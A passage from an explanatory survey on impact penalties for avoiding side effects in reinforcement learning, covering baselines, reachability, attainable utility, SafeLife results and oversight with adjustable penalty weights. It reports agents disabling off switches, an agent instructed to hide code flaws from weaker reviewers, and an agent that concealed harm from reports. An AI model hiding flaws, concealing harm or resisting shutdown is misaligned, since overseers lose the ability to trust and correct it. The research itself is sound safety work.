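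The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It can collect its reward and then end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. A delivery robot might hand over a meal and then take it away for the same reason.

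*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Rescuing the vase is penalized once, and from then on the baseline includes a rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to break it.

On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the comparison takes place, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to compare two projected futures in which the agent does nothing more, one starting after its action and the other after a step of inaction. The vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it on the belt.

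Even with this addition, the stepwise baseline can leave an agent with no reason to prevent a harm it has set in motion. In an example from 2020, an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the future breakage when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the baseline is what happens if it does nothing more, which is that the door stays open and the vase breaks, so it gains nothing by closing the door. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the door would never have been opened, so the agent has a reason to close it.

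Choosing a baseline partly means judging which changes to attribute to the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that inaction is the most common baseline in this literature.

### Relative reachability

The designer also has to choose the measure $d$. An obvious candidate is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

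$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If $\gamma_r=1$, distance doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting there.

One could then set $d$ to $1-R(s_t;s'_t)$, but this measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. The penalty would therefore be the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

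Relative reachability asks about all $n$ possible states, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, instead of only the baseline:

$$d_{RR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big\{0,\;R(s'_t;x_i)-R(s_t;x_i)\big\}$$

To compute the relative reachability penalty, the agent compares how reachable each state is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the current state. It then averages the decreases over all states, counting any increase as zero.

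A street has three flower beds that the robot can flatten but not restore. Each bed is either intact or flattened, so the street has eight possible states if we ignore the robot's position. With $\gamma_r=1$ and all three beds intact, the robot can reach all eight. If it flattens one bed, it can reach only the four states in which that bed is flat, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Flattening a second bed raises the penalty to 0.75, and a third raises it to 0.875.

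The penalty now rises with the damage, but each additional bed adds half as much as the one before. The owners of the second and third beds might reasonably object, since their flowers are worth as much as the first owner's.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals in a method they call attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns a function $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$, the highest return it could collect on $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then devoted itself to that goal. It doesn't pursue these goals. It only checks how much each action would change its ability to do so, compared with the no-op action $\varnothing$, which means doing nothing:

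$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The units of a random reward are arbitrary, so the penalty is divided by the total that the agent could collect after doing nothing:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

For example, a robot at the edge of a garden has three auxiliary goals. If it waits for a step, it could still collect rewards of 10, 8 and 6 on them, but if it steps onto the flowers, it could collect only 10, 5 and 3. The differences add up to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, and dividing by 24, the total after waiting, gives a penalty of 0.25. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in the experiments, stepping onto the flowers lowers the robot's reward by about 0.17, so the robot does it only if the shortcut gains more than that.

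The vertical bars make the penalty the same for gains in ability as for equal losses. Turner and colleagues penalized gains to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve almost no goals, so escaping shutdown would greatly increase what it could achieve. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from escaping.

#### Why random goals can protect a garden

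If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can change its reward and send it to the right one. But if it has already broken an expensive machine, changing the reward won't repair the machine. The damage interferes with every goal that needs the machine, probably including the correct goal, which the designers don't yet know. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the hope that an agent which stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the right one.

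The three flower beds show why the hope is reasonable. A random goal assigns a random value to each of the eight states, so each state is equally likely to have the highest value. Flattening a bed puts half the states out of reach, so the highest-valued state has a one-in-two chance of being lost. With five random goals, the chance that at least one goal's highest-valued state is lost is 31/32, or about 97%, even though nobody has told the robot what flowers are or who owns them.

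The same calculation holds for a street with a thousand beds, because flattening any one still removes half the possible states. A handful of random goals can cover all the beds, whereas a list needs a separate entry for each.

The protection is weaker for harms that rule out fewer futures. If an action put only 1% of the states out of reach, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of five random goals lost its favorite state. The penalty also can't protect the bed unless the agent's description of the world includes it, and inverse reward design had the same limit.

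### Possible future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a penalty of this kind from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the agent to do another task in the same place afterwards. For example, if the agent breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in the vase later.

The agent therefore gets an additional reward for how well it could do on an unknown next task. Each possible task $i$ is to reach some goal state, all goal states are equally likely, and $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps to that goal from state $s$, the task is worth $V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, and the additional reward in state $s_T$ is

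$$r_{aux}(s_T)=\beta\,D(s_T)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_T)$$

The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, which treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the task ends at any given step.

This version brings back the sushi problem. Some future tasks involve the sushi, so the agent does better if it keeps the customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents then set out for the same goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other:

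$$V_i^*(s_t,s'_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\,N_i(s'_t))}\big]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a goal that is three steps away for both agents is worth 0.73. If the real agent has made the goal harder to reach, so that it takes five steps, the value drops to 0.59. If the real agent has made the goal easier, the value stays at 0.73, because it still has to wait for the reference agent. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, every task that needs the sushi is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent has no reason to touch the plate.

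This provably removes the incentive to interfere when the environment involves no chance. In that case, the method also produces the same incentives as relative reachability, so the two penalties differ more in their justification than in what they do.

### Tests in small grids

The first experiments compared these choices in gridworlds that each gave the agent one opportunity for unwanted behavior. In the sushi grid, Krakovna and colleagues found that the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both caused interference when measured against the starting state, but not against either inaction baseline. In the vase grid, most penalties led the agent to put the vase back on the belt when they used the ordinary inaction baseline, but none did when they used the stepwise baseline.

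In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran seven agents through five levels. An agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points for causing the side effect, but it couldn't observe that loss. One agent had no change penalty, one used relative reachability, and five used versions of attainable utility preservation with random auxiliary goals.

| Level | Side effect to avoid | Agents that failed |
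|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No penalty |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces across the path | No penalty |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | All except the full method and its inaction-baseline version |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; inaction-baseline version |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Starting-state version |

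The full method passed all five, but it planned ahead with a perfect model of the grid. A version that learned by trial and error failed to leave the off switch alone.

The Damage level matters most for the comparison with a stakeholder vector because it shows that an objective can protect someone it doesn't list. The task reward counted only reaching the goal, and no agent's objective had an entry for the person in the path. The agent without a penalty walked into the person, while the six agents with penalties went around and still finished the task.

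However, the person in this level disappears from the grid after a collision, so no state that includes them can be reached again. The penalty would have protected a crate that vanished on contact in the same way. If the person had stayed on the grid with a broken wrist that the game didn't represent, the injury would not have increased the penalty.

The number of random goals mattered little. The standard setting was 30, but five were enough in the Options level. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's prospects on different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, it would presumably take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to discourage the side effect.

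The future-task experiments in 2020 added puzzles in which boxes block the way of an agent collecting coins. Pushing a box against a wall is quicker than going around it but may leave the box stuck. In the puzzle with three coins and three boxes, an agent with no penalty caused three side effects per run. An agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state also caused three, because collecting a coin already makes returning impossible, so getting a box stuck loses no further reward. The exact future-task method caused no side effects in the two-box puzzle but ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A small neural network that estimated the values caused 1.04 side effects per run on the three-box puzzle, about a third as many as with no penalty.

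### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a much larger test, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. Its levels have billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for creating gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green cells don't affect its reward, so they correspond to an unlisted party. The side-effect score measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of a run differs from what it would have been without the agent.

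Assigning a random number to each of billions of states was impractical, so the researchers had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could do on this reward, then trained on the real task with the penalty, whose weight rose gradually.

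| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, easier version | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells, new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The agent with the penalty did less damage to the green cells on every task than a comparison agent that used the same learning algorithm without one, and it earned less reward in only one case. The higher rewards in some cases are surprising, since a penalty can't improve the best possible score. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, so that it got closer to the best score in the time it had.

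They also tried a cruder penalty that counted every cell that differed from the starting state. On the task of removing red cells and the task with more green cells, this protected the green cells better than attainable utility preservation did, but the agent earned less reward. Those levels change little on their own, so differences from the starting state mostly show what the agent has disturbed. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

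The reason the method works in SafeLife is less clear. The flower-bed argument implies that more random goals should give more protection, but one auxiliary reward did better than four or eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who left it as an open question. They also tested the agents mainly on the levels used for training. Side effects tended to increase as the number of levels grew, although the penalized agents still caused fewer than the comparison agent.

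### Later tests

Researchers have more recently tested the penalty as part of a larger system. In *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025), agents learned basic skills before they received any task. Each skill was supposed to change one variable, such as how much of a resource the agent had collected. The agent received a penalty for leaving any other variable different from its value when the skill began.

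In one grid, the agent had to gather resources without trampling three plants, but its reward didn't account for the plants. Only the agents with these focused skills learned the real task, because each had already learned to gather resources without damaging anything. The method still depended on the researchers listing variables, including one for each plant, but they listed things in the world rather than the people who might care about them.

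*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests a case where someone needs the agent to change its environment. The case is based on an old Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, and in one layout a vat with a person trapped inside stands in the way.

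| Objective | Vats left intact | Person rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| With a penalty for side effects | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| With an empathy term | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| With both | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The agent with only a task reward smashed the vat to get past it and rescued the person inside by accident. With the penalty, which used random goals and the stepwise baseline, the agent left the vat intact and the person trapped. The empathy term rewarded actions that improved the trapped person's position, estimated as if the agent were in that position with its random goals.

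The penalty did what its designers intended, since the person was already trapped and would have stayed trapped without the agent. A penalty for change can stop an agent from making someone worse off, but it gives the agent no reason to help them. An entry in a stakeholder vector can do both, a difference that isn't visible in the garden example. Tong and colleagues got the best results overall by combining the two approaches, because the empathy term alone didn't stop the agent from smashing vats when nobody was inside.

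*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the idea to language-model agents. It replaces the random goals with scores from several overseers and changes the penalty weight during use.

### If the unlisted parties stay where they are

None of these experiments measures how much a penalty would improve an incomplete stakeholder vector, but the earlier result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about an agent that holds every unlisted attribute fixed, their Proposition 2, shows what a perfect penalty could do. Write $s_{\mathcal J}$ for the welfare of the listed parties, $s_{\mathcal K}$ for that of the others, and $s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}$ for the others' welfare at the start. The designer uses the proxy

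$$\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J})=U\big(s_{\mathcal J},\,s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}\big)$$

which is the true utility of a state in which the unlisted parties are exactly as they were. As long as they do stay as they were, $s_{\mathcal K}=s_{\mathcal K}^{(0)}$, so $\tilde U(s_{\mathcal J})=U(s)$. The proxy and the true utility are then the same number, and any gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

In the earlier example of four parties with a budget of 100 units, each party starts at 4 and the agent drives anyone it doesn't list to 0. Keeping the fourth party at 4 takes 16 units and leaves 84 for the other three, who each reach $\sqrt{28}\approx5.3$. The total is 19.9, compared with 17.3 when the agent can take from the fourth party and 20 at the optimum.

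| Parties listed | Total if the agent can take from the others | Total if the others stay at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 19.2 |
| Two | 14.1 | 19.7 |
| Three | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Four | 20 | 20 |

With this protection, the length of the list hardly matters. An agent that lists one party and leaves the rest alone does better than an unprotected agent that lists three. When many parties are listed, protection also lowers each one's outcome very little. In the example with 100 parties and 99 on the list, keeping the unlisted party at 4 lowers each of the others by less than 0.02.

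An agent that couldn't tell listed from unlisted parties might have to leave everyone at 4, for a total of 16, with 36 units unused. The general penalty form avoids this by having the agent maximize the three listed parties' welfare minus $\beta$ times the total change in all four parties' welfare. Raising a listed party's welfare by 1 adds 1 point and incurs a penalty of $\beta$, while lowering the fourth party's welfare only incurs a penalty. For any $\beta$ between about 0.43 and 1, the agent leaves the fourth party at exactly 4 and the total is again 19.9. At $\beta = 0.2$ the fourth party falls to 1.4, and when $\beta$ is above 1 the agent does nothing.

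So the agent doesn't need to know who is on the list, but its penalty must include the fourth party's welfare. The 19.9 figure assumes the agent can tell what to hold fixed, which is hard if the designer left that party out because she never thought of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to require an agent not to affect a large and unknown set of attributes.

The result also depends on where people start. If the fourth party begins at 1, the protected agent keeps it at 1, leaving it the worst off, while the others rise to 5.7. The total is 18.2.

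The methods in this section measure something else in place of the fourth party's welfare. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. They keep the fourth party's welfare at 4 only if lowering it would also change what the agent itself can do.

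## What impact penalties must still specify

An impact penalty can let harm through in its baseline, its measure of change or its weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) examine these three choices in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They see the penalty as a rough substitute for the hardest part of the reward to write, which is how the agent should treat everything unrelated to its task. This relies on an assumption from earlier work that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so large changes will usually make it worse. But a street full of steps and narrow sidewalks suits some people much better than others, and a robot that leaves it unchanged also preserves that inequality.

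### When doing nothing does harm

The inaction baselines work well for a cleaning robot, which can safely stop at any time, but a car on a highway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the stepwise baseline on a winding road is always a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

A delivery robot halfway across a street has the same problem. If it stops in the crosswalk and blocks a wheelchair user, the penalty is zero because stopping matches the stepwise baseline. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the robot never left the restaurant, so it would be penalized for blocking the crosswalk. But Lindner and colleagues note that this baseline can also be unsafe when a system takes over a car that a human is already driving.

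Assuming that an agent will do nothing after it acts can also make safe actions look dangerous. An agent that jumps and then does nothing can't prepare its landing, and a robot that leaves the curb appears to be choosing to stay in the road forever. Lindner and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent will follow its current policy instead. For the baseline, experts could write a policy they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes another baseline, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, based on the performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. That would suit the car better than inaction, though the baseline would include any harm the human driver does.

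### Undoing good results and blocking other people's changes

An agent is offsetting when it reverses its own earlier effects to get closer to the baseline. Suppose a robot earns 12 points for clearing a fallen branch from a sidewalk and must open a resident's gate to reach it. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the branch stays on the sidewalk and the gate stays shut, and the robot loses half a point per minute for each difference from that state. Twenty minutes remain, and the robot can reverse either change after two minutes. The stepwise version instead deducts 1 point once for each change, including a reversal.

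| What the robot does next | Score, inaction baseline | Score, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the sidewalk clear and the gate open | −8 | 10 |
| Leaves the sidewalk clear and shuts the gate | 1 | 9 |
| Puts the branch back and leaves the gate open | 1 | 9 |
| Puts the branch back and shuts the gate | 10 | 8 |

Everyone would presumably prefer the second row, but neither baseline selects it. Lindner and colleagues explain that people want the agent to reverse changes it made only on the way to its goal, such as opening the gate, but not the consequences of the finished task. The usual baselines encourage the agent to reverse both or neither.

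In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. A reward of 0.6 points per minute for a clear sidewalk would outweigh the penalty of 0.5. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the reversal may also be large enough to make the agent accept harm that follows from the finished task. They add that many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps earning points after finishing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

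They suggest using a causal graph to let the agent reverse anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. The graph would have to show that a clear sidewalk lets a wheelchair user get to the pharmacy. If that link is missing, nothing in the graph stops the robot from reversing her gain, so the designer must again specify channels.

Interference means blocking a change that somebody else is making. Krakovna and colleagues test for it by setting the task reward to zero. If some policy then earns more than the default course of events, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Suppose builders are about to replace a resident's front steps with a permanent ramp. The agent's future task is equally likely to need the steps or the ramp, and $\gamma = 0.9$. While the steps are there, the agent can do the steps task immediately, or the ramp task one time step later by letting the builders finish.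 The average value is $(1+0.9)/2 = 0.95$. Once the ramp is in place, only the ramp task is possible and the value drops to 0.5, so the agent gains by delaying the builders.

The imaginary reference agent removes the incentive to block the builders. In its world the builders have finished, so the task that needs the steps is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. Blocking the builders now gives $0.9/2 = 0.45$, and letting them finish gives 0.5. But this works only if the agent can predict that the builders would have come. If its model leaves them out, the reference world still has steps, and the agent treats the new ramp as a change to prevent.

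### Which changes count

Penalizing the amount of change can favor the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every ton of waste. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 points a day, but one releases 1 ton of toxic waste and the other releases 5 tons of oxygen. With a penalty weight of $\beta$, they score $10-\beta$ and $10-5\beta$, so no positive weight leads the system to choose the oxygen reaction. It runs the toxic one at positive weights up to 10 and shuts the plant down at higher weights.

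The designer could weight each kind of waste by its toxicity. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people most want to keep reachable, perhaps learning these weights from human feedback. That should help with harms people already recognize. Somebody still has to supply the values, though, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the designer can get these wrong, just as she could the original reward.

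Small actions can also have large effects that nobody minds. A robot that crosses a road delays one car, which misses a light, and an hour later many cars are not where they would otherwise have been. If the measure compares the position of every car, almost any action changes almost everything. A penalty light enough to let the robot move may then be too light to deter an injury. Better prediction makes this worse, because the robot can foresee more of the differences.

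Lindner and colleagues discuss two remedies from earlier work by Armstrong and Levinstein: describing the world more coarsely, or comparing probabilities instead of exact outcomes. A coarse measure such as average traffic on the street hardly changes when a robot crosses or when one resident can't get out of her driveway, so a penalty based on it would miss the harm to her.

### What other people can still do

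Penalties based on reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do. This often protects other people too, since a robot that needs a hallway has a reason to keep it clear. But a robot that can climb stairs loses nothing by breaking the lift that a wheelchair user needs.

Yang and colleagues argue that a person can lose influence even if every state stays reachable. Suppose a resident uses a button to choose whether an elevator waits upstairs or in the lobby, and she is equally likely to choose either. She has 1 bit of empowerment because the elevator's position shows which one she chose. A delivery agent that could always operate the elevator remotely then starts moving it on its own schedule and ignoring her button. The elevator still spends half its time on each floor, but its position no longer depends on her choice, so her empowerment falls to 0.

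The agent can still send the elevator to either floor, so the relative reachability penalty is zero. The attainable utility penalty is also zero if the agent can pursue its auxiliary goals as well as before. The resident may find the elevator on the right floor half the time, but only by luck.

The designer could penalize losses of other people's empowerment instead. That would catch the elevator case, but Krakovna and colleagues note that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another. If the resident's button now lets her choose only between the roof and a locked basement, she still has 1 bit of empowerment but can't leave the building. The agent would also need to know who the residents are and which buttons they have, which amounts to another list of stakeholders.

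### Help that a penalty discourages

The chemical plant's control system should use any free way it finds to capture carbon dioxide, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact penalty would discourage this. A penalty that counts only losses leaves more room for such improvements than one that counts every change, but it gives less protection in some other cases. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the reachability and attainable utility penalties prevented this when they counted all changes but not when they counted only losses.

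The baseline can also preserve existing harm. Krakovna and colleagues intend it to represent what happens by default, so bad outcomes of the default don't count as the agent's side effects. If a truck blocks a wheelchair ramp every morning, the robot has no reason to ask the driver to move. The robot could even park there itself without a penalty if the truck would have been there anyway. A stakeholder vector with an entry for the people who use the ramp would give the robot a reason to help.

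### Setting the weight

Designers often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent behaves as they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that if every reduction is the same size, a single one can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

In the earlier model of four parties, three of them listed, the agent works while fully protecting the fourth party only at penalty weights between about 0.43 and 1. A designer who tries 2.2, then 1.2, then 0.2 skips that range. The agent does nothing at the first two weights, and at the third it helps the listed parties at the fourth's expense. If she measures only the effects on the listed parties, she will probably conclude that 0.2 is the right weight.

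*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by Overman and Bayati, adjusts the weight while the agent is in use. At each step the agent scores several possible actions, including a cautious default $a_0$. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores each action. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score $q_i$ for an action differs from its score for the default:

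$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i \big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score. Somebody then records a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation rate that the designer will accept and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With both at 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean action lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean actions cancel one violation, so the weight is steady when one action in ten is a violation.

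Let $\bar\lambda$ be a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati assume that the default never causes a loss, so the weight can't rise more than one adjustment past $\bar\lambda$. A violation rate that stayed above the target would eventually push it past that limit. They therefore prove that the average loss through step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

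With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.1$, $\bar\lambda = 1$ and a starting weight of 0, the limit is 21% after 100 actions and about 11% after 1,000. This limit holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has chosen.

#### Experiments with adjustable penalties

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting other characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as five overseers, each assigned one kind of wrongdoing, such as dishonesty.

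| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 40 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 56 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates were fairly close to their targets. The loosest target did not lower the agent's reward in the first game, but lowered it by about a fifth in the second.

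They also ran a coding test with 300 tasks, in which weaker models reviewed the work of an agent that the experimenters had sometimes told to hide a flaw. With a target of 5%, 5.0% of the tasks ended with a flawed change to the code, compared with 55% without oversight. The agent solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% if it always took the cautious default.

A third experiment compared the method with a fixed attainable utility penalty, in a grid where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly equal violation rates, the adjustable version earned more reward (70 against 62). In a 70-step run for each season, it did less harm in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Its total harm was higher, at 116 against 107. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animal, so the controller had no information about how many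 were harmed.

#### Who records a violation

The guarantee covers recorded losses, and the designer decides what counts as a loss. In the adventure games, the same model that played also labeled 13 kinds of violation, in separate calls. Those labels also determined the default, the action with the fewest violations.

Suppose a delivery company records collisions but not blocked driveways. Each delivery that blocks a driveway without a collision counts as clean and lowers the weight on the overseers' objections by 0.01. Even if the overseers object strongly to blocked driveways, their objections count for less each time, until enough collisions occur to raise the weight. If recorded violations stay rare, the weight can reach zero, and the objections then have no effect. The general algorithm also allows negative weights, which would reward the agent for alarming its overseers, but the coding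 experiment did not let the weight fall below zero.

Incomplete records weaken the guarantee in proportion to what they miss. If people report only one violation in five, a recorded rate of 10% means an actual rate of 50%. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors that average out to zero matter less and less over time, and that limited reporting delays only slow the method down. But a consistent bias can persist, and harm to people outside the company's records is likely to produce one.

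The method also controls only an average, so all the violations could fall on one resident. The authors say it suits frequent problems better than very rare catastrophes.

### Lists and penalties compared

| | Stakeholder vector | Impact penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted people | Have no protection unless their interests overlap with those of a listed party | Have protection if harming them changes something the penalty measures |
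| Omitted harms | Can fall even on listed people | Go unpenalized if the agent's description of the world excludes them |
| Omitted channels | Lead to harm that the agent didn't predict | Matter less if the first link is a change the penalty measures |
| Information needed | People, measures, causal routes and weights | A safe default, a prediction of events without the agent, a measure and a weight |
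| Benefits forgone | Mainly help for unlisted people | Any help that the task doesn't require |
| Strong optimization | Can push unlisted people to their floor | Can find gains larger than the penalty, or harms the penalty doesn't measure |

Impact penalties can discourage some harms without a model of the channel through which they occur. In the earlier kitchen test, a robot knocked over a wet-floor sign because its model of the human was wrong. If the robot couldn't stand it back up, a reachability penalty would have given the robot a reason to go around the sign, even with no model of how people slip. The penalty would not help if the robot told the human that the floor was dry, because the human's false belief needn't change what the robot can do.

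Stakeholder lists are better than impact penalties at helping people and at showing whom the designer has considered. A resident would learn very little about that from a set of random auxiliary goals.

### Using both

Since the two methods fail in different places, a designer could list the parties she knows about and penalize changes to everything else. The four-party model shows why this is easier to tune than a penalty on all changes. If the penalty leaves out the listed parties' recorded welfare, any weight above about 0.76 keeps the fourth party at 4. The upper limit of 1 disappears because the agent is no longer penalized for helping the listed parties, so the designer can set a high weight from the start instead of searching for a narrow range.

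But she should exempt only what she records about the listed parties. If she exempts everything about them, the company in the earlier example could again improve its workers' waiting times by ending their conversations. A high weight is also safer in the model than on a real street, because the agent in the model can use spare units to help the listed parties without affecting the fourth. On a real street, nearly every delivery changes something for somebody who isn't on the list.

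#### Putting harm ahead of the task

A weighted penalty still allows the agent to do harm if the reward outweighs the penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, from November 2026, rules this out for a fixed set of harms. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had proposed that machines relate to people as a mother relates to her child. The paper's agent operates in a small simulated world where people get thirsty and ask for water. It can serve them, replace poisoned water or do its own task for a reward. An unanswered request expires after two steps.

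Each action gets a grade between 0 and 1, based on the least harm the agent can guarantee from then on if events go as badly as possible. Harmless actions get 1, letting a request expire gets 0.2, and poisoning somebody gets 0. The agent may take only actions with a grade of at least 0.5 for every recipient, or the highest-graded actions if none qualifies. It uses its own reward only to choose among those. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the agent has to replace it immediately. Working for one step first would harm nobody yet, but it would leave too little time to replace the water and serve it.

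The paper compares this rule with a fixed penalty. Serving water earns 3 points, so with a penalty of 10 for neglect, the agent abandons the thirsty person once its own task earns more than 13. A penalty of 1,000 only raises the threshold to 1,003. If the agent's values are known to lie between $-M$ and $M$, any penalty above $2M$ is enough. Under the constraint, harm stayed at its unavoidable level in all five runs, even when the reward for the agent's own task rose from 2 to 60.

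The constraint doesn't complete the list, though. People fix the definition of harm in advance, and the agent's description of each situation has to include everyone affected. In one variant, two people could ask for water but the description included only one of them. With two steps left, the agent's own work still had a grade of 1, although doing it would leave only one step, which was too little time to serve both people. In the version with four people, the old grades permitted 96 unsafe choices. A second variant left out the fact that water could run out (an omitted channel), and with four people and a single dose, the old grades permitted 24 unsafe choices.

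The agent may also influence the evidence of harm. In another test, it could hide a failure from the reports. An agent that learned from those reports did so on almost every step. Its reported harm was zero, while its actual harm was 22 times the unavoidable level. An agent that learned from the recipient's actual state caused only the unavoidable harm. A controller that sets a penalty from recorded violations would be vulnerable to the same concealment.

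Grading actions by their worst possible outcome could be difficult outside such a small world. On a busy street, a robot might injure somebody by moving or by standing still. If every action has the same worst case, every action gets the same grade, and the agent chooses based only on its own reward. To avoid this, a designer would have to ignore sufficiently unlikely injuries, and so decide how much risk each person should bear.

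She could still combine all three methods, with a constraint on the serious harms she can name, a list for the people she wants to help, and a penalty for other changes. This design leaves fewer gaps than the others here. But it would fail to protect the night-shift worker in the earlier example if the constraint, the list and the robot's description of the world all omitted noise.
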